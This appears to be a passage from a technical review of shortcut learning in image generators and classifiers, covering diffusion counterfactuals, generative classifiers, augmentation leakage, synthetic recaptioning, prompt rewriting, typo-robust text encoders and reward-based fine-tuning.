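In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) tried to generate counterexamples with a diffusion model trained only on the biased data. In one of their datasets, the colour, shape, size and orientation of simple objects were perfectly correlated, so any one of these properties was enough to predict the label.

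They trained a diffusion model on these pictures and stopped before it fitted them closely. At that point, it sometimes drew new combinations, such as a heart in a colour that hearts never had in training. The researchers then trained 100 classifiers together to label the real pictures correctly but disagree on 3,000 generated ones. A rule based on colour and a rule based on shape give different labels for a heart in an unfamiliar colour, so disagreement should push some classifiers towards shape.

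All 100 classifiers relied mainly on colour without the reward for disagreement, and at most 11% changed to another cue with it. Using real pictures with new combinations raised that maximum to 16%. In two datasets of faces, at most 23% and 9% of classifiers changed cue with the generated pictures. The paper's claim that this is enough to remove dependence on the shortcut is much too strong, because most classifiers still relied on it.

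These figures are shares of classifiers, not worst-group accuracies, so we can't compare them with the results for Waterbirds. The ensemble also produces several rules without identifying the right one. A few labelled counterexamples could identify it, but then the method would need labels.

With more training, the diffusion model of Scimeca and colleagues reproduced its data more exactly and drew fewer new combinations of properties. Some of its early new combinations may have been drawing errors, because their share was highest when the pictures were worst. The small models of Okawa and colleagues gained new combinations as training went on, but their data, unlike that of Scimeca and colleagues, contained examples that separated the properties.

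### Classifying with a generator

The remedy in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, mentioned earlier, is to classify with a model that learns to generate the input. An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of label y given picture x. Once the background gives the right answer for most training pictures, the loss on them is close to zero and there is little pressure to learn about the bird. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the whole picture given the label, so the background alone is never enough. It then picks the label with the largest value of

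p(x | y) × p(y).

For pictures, the researchers used a diffusion model as the classifier. They added noise to each picture, had the model predict the noise once for each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest average error. They trained every model from scratch and used no property labels for tuning, so their figures aren't comparable with those of Liu and colleagues. The table gives percentage accuracy for the worst group or, for Camelyon17, a new hospital.

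| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best other method without generation | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17, tissue slides | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW, satellite pictures | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier has a very large lead on Waterbirds. Part of that lead depended on a pretrained encoder that compresses the images, but the classifier still scored 61.7% with a simple substitute. On CelebA, its lead over a method that only balances the classes is negligible. On CivilComments, it was 79.8% accurate on ordinary test data, compared with 90.6% for a classifier trained the ordinary way.

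An experiment on CivilComments helps isolate the cause. A model trained to predict the label scored 35.7% on the worst group, while one with the same architecture and size trained to predict the text from the label scored 61.4%. A model trained to predict the text and then the label scored 35.4%, so learning to generate text helped only when the model generated it from the label.

The advantage doesn't hold for all data. In a simulation, one feature was the right cue, another was a shortcut that worked 90% of the time, and more than a thousand others were noise. A simple generative method barely used the shortcut when the right cue varied little within each class. When the right cue was four times as variable, it did worse than the ordinary method, even on examples where the shortcut failed. The generative method seems to rely on the most consistent cue, even when that cue is the shortcut.

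### Why image generators can still be brittle

These results seem to conflict with the failures of text-to-image models, which also learn to generate the whole picture. Part of the explanation is that a generative classifier is correct whenever the picture is more probable given the right label than given the wrong one, even if both probabilities are tiny. On CelebA, the generative classifier reached 90% accuracy although the faces it generated had obvious defects.

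The paper makes the same point with a formula. Take a good generative classifier p(x | y) and mix it with any other source of pictures, q(x), that ignores the label:

λ p(x | y) + (1 − λ) q(x).

If the labels are equally common, the second term adds the same amount for every label, so the classifier's decisions stay the same. But with λ = 0.01, 99% of the pictures the model generates come from q. A model can therefore classify perfectly even though almost none of the pictures it generates match the label.

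The input is also different. A generative classifier has to account for every part of the picture, but nothing forces a text-to-image model to use every word of the caption. Suppose that 99% of bananas in the training pictures are yellow and 1% are blue, and that every caption gives the colour correctly. A model that ignores the colour word is left with an uncertainty of

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

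per banana. For cars in ten equally common colours, the figure is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Learning to use the colour word therefore reduces the loss about 40 times as much for a car as for a banana. The model could learn the shape of a banana in full detail and still have little reason to learn that "blue" applies to it. If it learned a general rule from the cars, it could apply that to bananas too, but nothing guarantees that it will.

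### What web captions leave out

A model can also learn from captions which properties to ignore, without anyone labelling those properties. Gal (2021), in *Why I Wouldn't Trust OpenAI's CLIP to Drive My Car*, describes how this could work in CLIP. People write "I took a picture of my dog" wherever the dog is in the frame. Training pulls each picture's vector towards its caption's vector, so pictures with the dog on the left and on the right end up with similar vectors. Gal calls this a "soft" invariance because it comes from the data and not from the model's architecture. It may not extend to cases missing from the data. If every dog in the training pictures is on the ground, the model might not recognise one in the air.

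This invariance requires no property labels, but it also means that nobody chooses which properties CLIP learns to ignore. If dashcam pictures with red and green traffic lights all have the caption "a black car in front of me", training encourages CLIP to ignore the colour of the light. Gal reports that CLIP did very badly when his group tested it on traffic lights, but gives no figures. He presents the argument as informal and acknowledges that some captions would mention the light. CLIP is also trained to distinguish each picture from others in its batch, which encourages it to keep some details.

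The effect of leaving a property out of the captions depends on how much the property varies in the generator's training images. If dogs appear all over the frame and captions don't say where, the generator should learn to vary their position. But if the property hardly varies, the generator can associate it with the noun, as Park and colleagues' model did with red triangles.

Gal's argument concerns different pictures with the same caption, but to learn that two wordings mean the same thing, a model needs similar pictures with different captions. The web contains some of these by chance, and recaptioning can add more.

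### A generator's mistakes have no class label

Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure can't be applied directly to a text-to-image model because they need a class label to define an error, such as classifying a waterbird as a landbird. Training a generator on a picture of a blue banana gives only a loss that measures how well it predicted the picture. Developers could repeat the examples with the highest loss, but these would include cluttered scenes and pictures with the wrong caption as well as blue bananas. Jo and colleagues' objection to using errors would apply especially strongly to noisy web captions.

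The other classifier methods also use class labels, though not always to define errors. SAGE forms its clusters within each class, and the disagreeing ensembles need labels for the real pictures. A generative classifier needs a short list of possible labels to compare, whereas a text-to-image prompt can describe almost anything.

An automated judge could supply the missing errors by checking whether a generated picture matches its prompt. But developers would have to trust the judge, which may have the same bias toward yellow bananas as the generator. Known transformations avoid this problem because the developer can calculate the right answer. If the input is an inverted puzzle, the target is the inverted solution, so the developer needs neither a class label nor a judge.

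## Training on altered images

Data augmentation with a known transformation needs no property labels, because a program that inverts a training picture can record that it did so and calculate the colour of every new pixel. Classifiers are easy to train this way because the labels stay the same, but generators are harder because they learn to produce the pictures themselves. Jun, Child and colleagues (2020) point out in *Distribution Augmentation for Generative Modeling* that an altered training picture distorts what a generative model learns unless it could pass for an original.

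### How inversion leaks into ordinary output

Suppose a developer inverts a share p of the training pictures, leaves the captions alone and gives the model no sign of the change. If y is the distribution of ordinary pictures and Gy is the distribution of their negatives, the model learns to reproduce the mixture

(1 − p) y + p Gy.

If each training image has its colors inverted with probability p = 0.1, a user who asks for a red car gets a color negative about one time in ten. This is called augmentation leakage, and it happens because the model has fit its training data correctly.

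A model that often produces unwanted negatives can have almost the same training loss as one that never does. Jun and colleagues trained on pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, which have 3,072 colour values, and measured the loss in bits per value (lower is better). One bit is enough to record whether a picture is a negative. Spread over the whole picture, that is about 0.0003 bits per value, out of a total of roughly 2.7.

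To measure the effect, they altered 99% of the training pictures with RandAugment, a mix of random alterations designed for classifiers. Giving the model information about the alterations lowered its FID from 42.0 to 21.1 but barely improved its bits per value, from 2.715 to 2.708. Leakage was also hard to undo. After 10 to 100 further passes through the unaltered originals, the model trained without this information produced clean pictures about as rarely as before.

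### Altering what the discriminator sees

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which makes pictures, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish them from the real pictures in the training set. The generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator can't tell from real ones. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) randomly altered both the real and the generated pictures before the discriminator received them. Even if the discriminator hardly ever receives an unaltered picture, the generator can still learn to make pictures without the alterations.

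Inversion shows why. Let *a* be the share of ordinary pictures among those the generator makes, with negatives making up the rest. After the program inverts a share p of them at random, the share of ordinary pictures reaching the discriminator is

(1 − p)a + p(1 − a) = p + (1 − 2p)a.

If every real picture is ordinary, the corresponding share for real pictures is 1 − *p*. The two shares are equal only if (1 − 2*p*)(1 − *a*) = 0, so *a* must be 1 unless *p* = 1/2. At *p* = 1/2, half of each set is negatives whatever the generator does, so the discriminator can't use the share of negatives to tell the sets apart.

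The same result follows from the matrix that mixes the two shares, with rows (1 − p, p) and (p, 1 − p). Its eigenvalues are 1 and 1 − 2p. The total number of pictures stays the same, while the difference between the ordinary and the negative share is multiplied by 1 − 2p. The original distribution can therefore be recovered unless p = 1/2.

The original distribution can still be hard to recover in practice. Suppose 10% of the generator's pictures are negatives, and every picture is inverted with probability p before the discriminator sees it. With p = 0.1, the discriminator sees ordinary pictures 82% of the time when they come from the generator and 90% of the time when they come from the training set. With p = 0.4, the figures are 58% and 60%, and such a small difference is difficult to learn from.

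Karras and colleagues define p differently, as the probability of applying each alteration. Applying a flip leaves the picture unchanged half the time, so the share of flipped pictures is p/2 and the factor becomes 1 − p. In their experiments with rotations and continuous colour changes, leaks were unlikely when their p was below about 0.8. For a flip, that would mean altering up to about 40% of the pictures.

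An earlier method trained the discriminator to score a picture and its altered copy the same. Karras and colleagues found that this lets the alterations leak into generated images, because a discriminator that ignores shifts can't penalise the generator for shifting its pictures. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, gives the same explanation. Similarly, if any automated judge of generated images is invariant to colour inversion, a generator trained against it can produce negatives without penalty.

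Altering the images given to the discriminator keeps negatives out of the generator's output, so the generator does not learn to continue an inverted puzzle. Karras and colleagues used this technique to stop the discriminator from memorising small training sets. With 2,000 photographs of faces, colour changes helped modestly and geometric changes helped much more. With 140,000 pictures, every kind of alteration they tried was harmful. The technique is still in use, and *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) describes a version that shifts images and erases patches but does not change colours.

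### Giving the model the alteration as an input

Jun and colleagues solved the problem for likelihood models, which learn to assign high probability to the training pictures. For each picture x and alteration t, the model learns p(t(x) | t), the probability of the altered picture given the alteration. To draw an unaltered picture, the user sets t to "no change".

*Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) applies the same idea to diffusion. The researchers rotated, stretched, shifted or mirrored training pictures before adding noise, and gave the model nine numbers describing the change. They set all nine to zero when generating images. They mirrored half of all pictures from left to right, the share at which the GAN method fails, but saw no leakage, even when they applied every alteration to every picture. Because the nine numbers identify which pictures are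 mirrored, the model doesn't have to learn the distribution of ordinary pictures from an unlabeled mixture.

Image quality improved a little. On a set of face photographs, FID fell from 2.60 to 2.39 with one network design and from 2.81 to 2.53 with another. But the researchers used only geometric alterations, because they had found colour corruption "consistently harmful" for diffusion models. They give no figures for that harm, so we can't tell how large it was or whether a clean inversion would also cause it.

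Hou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Score Augmentation for Diffusion Models*, alter the picture after adding noise. If x is the picture, n the noise and T the alteration, they train the model D so that

D(T(x + n)) = T(x).

This method trains the model for equivariance directly. The alterations included scaling the brightness. Halving the brightness of a noisy picture also halves the noise, which gives the model a clue that the picture is altered and can prevent leakage.

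Inversion provides no such clue. Diffusion models commonly use a scale from −1 to 1, on which inversion replaces x with −x. The noisy picture x + n becomes −x − n, and because the noise is symmetric, −n is statistically the same as n. The method is then equivalent to inverting the picture before adding the noise, so the inversion would leak into generated images unless the model also received the alteration as an input.

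Hou and colleagues report large gains when the model had no other augmentation. On CIFAR-10, one model's FID fell from 4.05 to 2.35, but it fell only from 2.07 to 2.05 when the model already trained with geometric alterations. On the much larger ImageNet, FID fell from 19.26 to 18.75.

Another way to limit leakage is to use altered pictures only for part of the diffusion process. In *How Far Can We Go With ImageNet for Text-to-Image Generation?*, Degeorge, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) trained text-to-image models on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures, some of which they altered by pasting in a piece of another picture. They used these composites only at high noise levels, where the noise hides the seams. The composites helped the models combine objects as requested, and reduced overfitting in the models that worked on compressed images. This method would probably not work for inverted pictures.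 An image's layout and its broad pattern of light and dark form at high noise levels, so the model would still learn to produce negatives.

### When the input already shows the inversion

These methods don't address puzzles whose panels are inverted without the user saying so. If the model has learned that a setting of "no change" means ordinary colours, the setting contradicts the panels, and the model may complete the puzzle in the wrong colours. The safeguard against leakage could therefore keep the model from using a skill the user needs.

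It would be better to leave out the extra input and invert the colours of the whole training example, including the solution. The visible panels then show which colours to use, so the model can learn to match them. Developers would have to restrict this to examples that include an input image. In a model like DALL·E, which treats the given panels as the start of its output, they would also have to compute the loss only on the missing part. Otherwise the model would learn to start some pictures in inverted colours when it has only a text prompt.

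Images altered in a known way can also serve as examples of what a model should avoid. *ColorFLUX* (2026), a paper on colouring old photographs, uses a program to weaken a picture's colour, contrast or brightness, then trains the model on pairs in which the original is the better version. A program could similarly pair a puzzle's correct solution, drawn in inverted colours, with the same drawing in the original colours as the worse version.

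### An inverted red car is cyan

When a picture has a caption, the program has to change that too. A picture of a cyan car with the caption "a red car" teaches the model the wrong meaning of "red". Other alterations can also make the text wrong. *Robust Change Captioning in Remote Sensing* (2025) keeps the captions for pairs of aerial pictures after blurring or brightening but updates them after mirroring or rotation. The developers of *VIBE* (2026), an image editor that follows written instructions, switched off mirroring when the prompt contained a word such as "left". *RePercENT* (2026), which concerns learning from images and text together, leaves out changes of hue and saturation because colour can carry meaning.

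Inverting the colours of only those pictures whose captions don't mention colour, as in *VIBE*, would be a poor solution, because an inverted banana would still have the caption "a banana" and the model would learn to draw some bananas blue without being asked.

Replacing the colour words in the captions is better but unreliable. A program that swaps each colour word for its opposite would also rewrite "white wine" and "Red Square". Many captions also imply a colour without stating it. "Snow on a sunny day" has no colour word to replace, though the inverted image shows black snow and a brown sky.

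A small mismatch between caption and image may do little harm. *i1* (2026), an openly published recipe for training text-to-image models, compares captions written for the whole picture with captions written after cropping, which may remove some objects. The resulting models performed similarly. But cropping usually removes things at the edge, while inverting the colours makes every colour word in the caption wrong.

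The most direct solution is to caption the image "a colour negative of a red car". The caption is then true, and the added words distinguish negatives from ordinary pictures, as the extra input does in the methods above. *VIBE* handled other effects this way, training its editor to apply and remove sepia, greyscale, blur and noise on instruction, and pairing instructions such as "do nothing" with unchanged pictures.

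Such captions would teach a model about negatives, but not necessarily that a banana can be blue. A different colour change is more useful for teaching that. Replacing each value x in a pixel with 2m − x, where m is the average of the pixel's red, green and blue values, turns the hue to its opposite and keeps the average brightness. A yellow pixel with values (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) has an average of 0.6 and becomes (0.3, 0.4, 1.1), which is blue once the program cuts the last value to 1. The banana keeps its natural highlights and shadows, which it would lose in a negative. Pictures like this, captioned "a blue banana", weaken the correlation between bananas and yellow in the training data.

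But the green leaves behind the banana also turn purple, so the caption has to account for them too. Degeorge and colleagues used a captioning model to describe their composites, and one could describe the altered picture here, provided it doesn't default to calling the banana yellow.

### Image quality is not robustness

The main studies of augmentation for generators measured the quality of ordinary output, and none appears to have tested whether augmentation makes a generator more robust to colour inversion.

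| Study | Changes of colour in training | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues | Exchanging the colour channels; RandAugment | Likelihood and image quality |
| Karras and colleagues | Brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, swapping light and dark | Image quality |
| *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* | None in the final recipe | Image quality |
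| Hou and colleagues | Brightness | Image quality |
| Degeorge and colleagues | None | Image quality, visual appeal and match with the prompt |

Most of these models could not have taken an inverted puzzle as a prompt, since they generate pictures from random noise, sometimes with a category label. The autoregressive models of Jun and colleagues are an exception, because a tester could give one the top half of a picture in negative and check whether it completes the bottom half in negative too.

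Image quality is also a poor substitute for this test, because a model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Jun and colleagues reached their best likelihood, 2.53 bits per value, by training on rotated, transposed, colour-swapped and rearranged pictures. But that model's FID was 42.9, worse than the 27.8 of a model of the same size trained only with mirroring. They suspect that the model was too small to keep so many alterations apart. Developers who choose augmentations by FID alone might reject one that makes a model sturdier.

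### One skill or two

A model that receives "inverted" as an input might learn one way of drawing a cat and a rule for turning the picture into a negative, or it might learn to draw ordinary cats and negatives of cats separately. What it learned from ordinary pictures would carry over to negatives only in the first case.

Jun and colleagues found some indirect evidence that models share skills between altered and ordinary pictures. When they trained a small, 15-million-parameter model on pictures with swapped colour channels as well, its loss on ordinary pictures fell from 2.82 to 2.75 bits per value. Rotation lowered it to 2.69. If the skills were unrelated, they would compete for the model's limited capacity, and the extra task should have raised the loss on ordinary pictures. Augmentation can also help by preventing memorisation, but that explanation is less likely for a model too small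 to memorise much.

The benefit depended on model size and the kind of alteration. Models with only 2 million parameters did worse with augmentation than without it, apparently because they lacked the capacity. Presenting the pixels in fixed random orders raised the loss of the 15-million-parameter model to 2.88. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* speculates that geometric alterations help because removing noise is much the same task however the picture is turned.

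A model can also fail to use the input that describes the alteration. When Jun and colleagues tried their method on Flow++, a different type of generative model, its loss improved from 3.08 to 2.98. But many of the vectors for different alterations ended up with similar values, and pictures requested in different orientations looked alike.

Researchers could test this directly by training a model on ordinary pictures of everything and on negatives of everything except cats, then asking it for a negative of a cat. That negative corresponds to the missing cell in Park and colleagues' grid, with "inverted" in place of "blue". For puzzles, researchers could leave one type of rule out of the inverted examples. A model with a shared skill should still solve inverted puzzles of that type, while a model with two separate skills would need to learn every rule twice, once for ordinary puzzles and once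 for inverted ones.

### From one alteration to another

There is little reason to expect training on one alteration to protect a model against others. Training classifiers on shifted and mirrored digits lowered their accuracy on negative images, and training with random colour shifts recovered only part of the accuracy lost on photographs. Hou and colleagues found that combining alterations improved image quality more than any single alteration, but they didn't test the models on an alteration missing from training.

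Each alteration also breaks only some correlations. Mirroring images breaks the link between an object and the side it usually appears on, but leaves every diagram dark on light. Inverting the colors changes the dark-on-light pattern but leaves objects on their usual sides. Developers can combine many alterations, but they have to think of each one, so they can't target shortcuts that nobody suspects.

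Training on one alteration is more likely to help with another if the two are related. Researchers could test this with inversion, which combines two of the colour changes that Karras and colleagues used. One rotates the hue by half a turn, replacing x with 2m − x. The other swaps light and dark but keeps the hue, replacing x with x + 1 − 2m. Applying one after the other gives 1 − x, except where values fall outside the range and have to be cut off. Researchers could train a model on puzzles with each change separately, never with both, then test it on fully inverted ones. If it failed, they would have to include full inversion in the training data, even though the model can already handle each change separately.

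## Training on altered captions and with automatic feedback

Developers who alter training images have to choose each alteration in advance. A captioning model can describe the colours, positions and backgrounds in every training image without anyone listing them first. Its captions partly replace property labels, but an image generator trained on them also learns the captioning model's mistakes.

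### How OpenAI recaptioned its training images

Betker, Goh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, describe how OpenAI prepared the training data for DALL·E 3. Web captions often leave out details people find obvious, such as the colours, sizes, number and positions of objects. Others hardly describe the picture; the text attached to one photograph of a bathtub advertised a plumbing website.

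OpenAI's captioner is a language model that also receives CLIP's vector for the picture. If t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of a caption and F(i) is the vector for image i, training maximises (in slightly simplified form)

Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁; F(i)).

This captioner learned from web captions and, like them, tended to leave out details. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on a small set of captions that described only the main subject, so that it wrote short synthetic captions. They fine-tuned another copy on long captions that also covered the background, style, colours and any visible text. The short caption for the bathtub mentions a white modern tub on a wooden floor. The long one adds three hanging lamps, a window and a potted plant.

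They then trained identical diffusion models on the same images with different captions. One model had only the original captions, one had 95% short synthetic captions and one had 95% long synthetic captions. The other 5% in the last two sets were original captions, which keep the training text closer to what people write. Without them, a model can learn to depend on quirks of the captioner. For example, Betker and colleagues say that a model whose training captions all begin with a space would work badly on prompts that don't.

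Each model generated 50,000 images, and CLIP scored how well they matched their prompts. With original captions as prompts, both models trained on synthetic captions did slightly better than the baseline, by less than two points on a 100-point scale. With long synthetic captions as prompts, the improvement was clearer but still under three points. This test favours the model trained on long captions, because the same captioner wrote both its training captions and the test prompts. CLIP is weak at matching colours to objects, so its scores can't show whether the models got better at assigning colours.

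DALL·E 3 scored 81.1% on a benchmark of colour prompts, compared with 59.2% for DALL·E 2. Betker and colleagues warn that DALL·E 3 has many other improvements, so the difference can't all be attributed to the captions. Recaptioning has also helped outside OpenAI. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) reports improvements across the board after fine-tuning a model on synthetic captions.

### What changes when the caption states the colour

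When a picture of a yellow banana is captioned only "a banana", the model can link the colour only to the noun. If the caption is "a yellow banana", the model can link the colour to the word "yellow", and it can also learn what colour words mean from pictures of cars and shirts. A request for a blue banana then combines two things the model has learned separately. Complete descriptions had the same effect in Park and colleagues' experiment with red triangles.

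However, fuller captions don't change the training images. Nearly every banana in them is still yellow, so the model still learns to rely on colour words mainly from objects whose colours vary.

Changing only the training captions can change how often a model depicts people in an occupation as men. In *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Stable Diffusion 1.1 on the same million images with different captions, then prompted them for people in 150 occupations. The copies trained on synthetic captions generated men more often than the copy trained on web captions, which mentioned men less often. The captions didn't fully determine the result. Fewer than 30% of the psychologists in the training images and captions were men, but about 80% of the generated psychologists were. Brack and colleagues suspect that the training set contained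 too few psychologists to have much influence.

With recaptioning, developers write a small set of example captions instead of describing a whole dataset by hand, but the captioner may share the bias they want to remove. Suppose one banana in 100 is blue, and the captioner calls half of the blue ones yellow but makes no other colour errors. It gets the colour right for 99.5% of bananas, so developers who checked only its average accuracy would miss that it mislabels half of the counterexamples.

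OpenAI found similar problems in DALL·E 3, which was unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of" and "underneath". Betker and colleagues list a horse riding an astronaut among its common failures, and they attribute the trouble with positions to the captioner's own difficulty with them. The captioner may have this difficulty because it receives the picture only as a CLIP vector, so it can't describe anything the vector leaves out. The captioner also invented species names for plants and birds, and DALL·E 3 was unreliable when a prompt named a particular species.

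Accuracy may therefore matter more than length. *Precision or Recall?* (2024) compares generators trained on synthetic captions from three captioning models. BLIP-2's captions gave about a third as much information as uform's but were more accurate, and the generator trained on them was better at combining objects and properties.

### Long prompts and automatic rewriting

A model trained mostly on long captions works best with long prompts, but users often type short ones. OpenAI therefore had GPT-4 expand each prompt before passing it to the image model, with instructions to write a very detailed description of 15 to 80 words. In an example included with the instructions, a request for a man holding a sword becomes a pale figure with long white hair in a dark forest, holding a glowing sword above his head.

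Betker and colleagues tested the effect on DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts. A vision-language judge checked each image against the original prompt, even when the image model had received the expanded one. These are the percentages of correct images:

| Model | Original prompts | Prompts expanded by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70.4 | 81.0 |
| DALL·E 2 | 49.0 | 52.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 46.9 | 51.1 |

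DALL·E 3 gained 10.6 points and the other two gained about four. The larger gain is consistent with training on long captions having made DALL·E 3 more dependent on long prompts, though the models differ in other ways. GPT-4 also did some of the reasoning when it expanded the prompts. For a prompt about paying for a tiny pizza with a giant coin, it described a customer holding the coin and a cashier handing over the pizza. Because the expansion added this kind of detail, the 10.6 points don't measure brittleness to a trivial change.

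Rewriting prompts can still hide an image model's brittleness. If the rewriter turns two wordings into the same description, the images will be equally good, however sensitive the image model is to wording. For example, GPT-4 turned one badly misspelled DrawBench prompt into a clean description of a small boat with oars, sails or an engine. The image model never received the typos, so its success doesn't show how it handles them.

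The sensitivity returns when the rewriter changes the prompt's meaning or describes two equivalent prompts differently. In the dialect test, for example, rewriting recovered only part of the performance DALL·E 3 lost. Rewriting also helps current models, as it did for GPT-Image-2.5 on counterfactual prompts. Researchers therefore have to switch rewriting off to test whether an image model itself has become less brittle.

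Rewriting requires no labelled images, but it fills in details from the language model's associations. The man with the sword, for example, didn't have to be pale or have white hair. If the language model usually adds the same details, they will appear in the images even if the image model isn't biased towards them.

### Caption length, variety and style

Brack and colleagues also compared ways of writing the training captions. They trained each copy of Stable Diffusion for four passes over the same images in the same order, so that only the captions differed. They tested each copy on more than 1,000 short prompts and three longer versions of each, generating ten images per prompt. PickScore, a model trained on human preferences, measured how well the images matched the prompts. Another measure tracked how much images made from the same prompt varied.

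A stronger captioning model led to better prompt following, but training on long captions caused problems with short prompts. After training on long captions from two weaker captioners, the generator followed very short prompts less well than before. With the strongest captioner, prompt following improved at every prompt length, but the images for short prompts became bland and similar, often with a plain grey background. The long captions had described every aspect of a picture, so the model had learned little about what to do when a prompt left most of them out.

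The model trained with a caption of random length for each picture had the best PickScores overall, produced more attractive images and lost less variety. The researchers also tried a new random-length caption for each pass through the data, and captions written in the voices of 20 characters, such as a chef, a poet and a child. They checked most of these choices on a second benchmark, GenAI-Bench, with VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to rate how well an image matches its prompt on a scale from 0 to 1.

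| Training captions | VQAScore |
|---|---|
| Original web captions | 0.602 |
| Long synthetic captions | 0.658 |
| Random length, same caption on every pass | 0.650 |
| Random length, new caption on each pass | 0.655 |
| Random length, written in different voices | 0.631 |

The first three synthetic sets are nearly tied. With a standard deviation of about 0.21 between images, the difference of 0.008 between long and random-length captions would exceed two standard errors only with more than 5,000 independent images per model. The case for random length therefore rests mainly on the appearance and variety of the images. The captions in different voices did worse than the other synthetic ones, but still better than web captions. Variety in style apparently doesn't help if it makes the captions less useful as descriptions. For example, a poet's caption for a smoothie bowl mentions a symphony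 of flavours but barely describes how the bowl looks.

Studies disagree about whether giving each image several captions helps. Brack and colleagues found no clear benefit, even with as few as 66,000 training images. *i1* reports that five captions per image improved results, especially when images were scarce. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) likewise found that choosing at random among five synthetic captions worked better than always using the captioner's top caption. The results may differ because Brack and colleagues continued training a model that had already learned from a huge variety of web captions and so had less to gain.

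### Training on paraphrases

One form of paraphrase augmentation pairs each picture with several captions, such as "a dog chasing a ball" and "a ball being chased by a dog". A language model can write the paraphrases, so nobody has to label the pictures.

None of these caption studies measured the brittleness gap, however, because they report only averages for prompt following. Brack and colleagues used four versions of each prompt, but the longer ones ask for extra details, so comparing them doesn't measure the gap either. A direct test would train two models on the same images and facts, one with a single wording and one with several, then compare them on sentence patterns that neither had seen. The patterns need to be new because the model trained on several wordings might have learned only the ones the paraphraser uses most.

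Automatic rewording also makes mistakes. *Robustness in Both Domains* cites an earlier study of attacks on language models in which 56.5% of the altered sentences had changed meaning, although the method was supposed to preserve it. Ordinary paraphrasing should change the meaning less often than these attacks, but each time it does, the mismatched pair teaches the model to ignore a real difference. If the paraphraser rewrites "a dog chasing a ball" as "a ball chasing a dog", the model learns that word order doesn't matter.

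### A text encoder that tolerates typos

*Robustness in Both Domains* avoids most of this difficulty by changing only single characters. The researchers trained a new version of CLIP's text encoder to give a misspelled caption nearly the same vector that the original encoder gave the correct one. If f₀ is the original encoder, f the new one, S a caption and S′ a misspelled version, training minimises

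max over S′ of ‖f₀(S) − f(S′)‖².

The comparison with the original encoder matters because a method that only pulled f(S) and f(S′) together could succeed by giving every caption the same vector.

For each caption, a program tries a space at 50 random positions and keeps the most damaging position. It then tries 50 random characters there and trains on the most damaging one. The program rejects changes that create a new English word. For example, changing one letter of "bear" can produce "beer", and a generator that then draws a beer has followed the prompt correctly. Training used 80,000 captions and no property labels.

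The researchers put the new encoders into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL without retraining the generators. They then searched for the most harmful typos in MS-COCO captions. The table shows the CLIPScore between the correctly spelled caption and the image.

| Generator and text encoder | No typo | 1 character | 2 characters | 4 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 31.50 | 27.53 | 22.96 | 17.42 |
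| Stable Diffusion 1.5, new | 31.00 | 27.96 | 25.23 | 20.25 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, original | 31.90 | 28.33 | 24.65 | 19.07 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, new | 31.80 | 29.37 | 27.14 | 22.45 |

When two characters in a prompt were changed, the new encoders reduced the loss by about a third for both generators. On correct prompts, performance fell by 0.5 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.1 for Stable Diffusion XL. This is the best evidence here that training can reduce brittleness in image generation with little loss on correct prompts, although the typos were deliberately chosen and the generators are older.

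The vectors improved much more than the images did. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one changed character, the similarity between the vectors for the correct and misspelled captions rose from 0.56 to 0.87, while the CLIPScore rose by only 0.43. Measuring the encoder alone would have made the remedy look much more effective than it was.

The same work also shows that training for invariance can reduce sensitivity. One version of CLIP classified photographs with 74.7% accuracy before the text training and 72.6% afterwards. When the training typos could form new words, accuracy fell to 65.5%. Such typos can teach the encoder to ignore differences it needs, such as the one between "bear" and "beer".

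Typos are a narrow kind of rewording, and nothing suggests that an encoder that tolerates them also tolerates paraphrases. When the researchers reconstructed captions from the new encoders' vectors, they recovered more words than before, but the word order was still mostly wrong. Zhou and colleagues' remedy for dialect words had a similar design and worked well for them, but it needed pairs of synonyms.

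### Rewarding correct images

Reinforcement learning can train a model on combinations that no photograph shows. The model generates several images from a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes images like the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using prompts in the style of GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check the objects in an image and their number, colour and position.

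For counting, the reward is 1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested. The method then compares images made from the same prompt, giving each an advantage of

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose the prompt asks for four giraffes and the model's four images show 4, 4, 3 and 2. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and the advantages are about 0.9, 0.9, −0.3 and −1.5. Training makes the first two images more likely and the last one much less likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

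A program made the training prompts by combining objects and properties at random, so they can include things like purple broccoli. A model that gives each object its usual colour receives less reward on such prompts, which should weaken the shortcut directly. After training, scores improved on every test below.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of one object | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Different colours for two objects | 0.52 | 0.86 |
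| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| All GenEval tests | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| All tests, with 20 types of object left out of this training | 0.64 | 0.90 |
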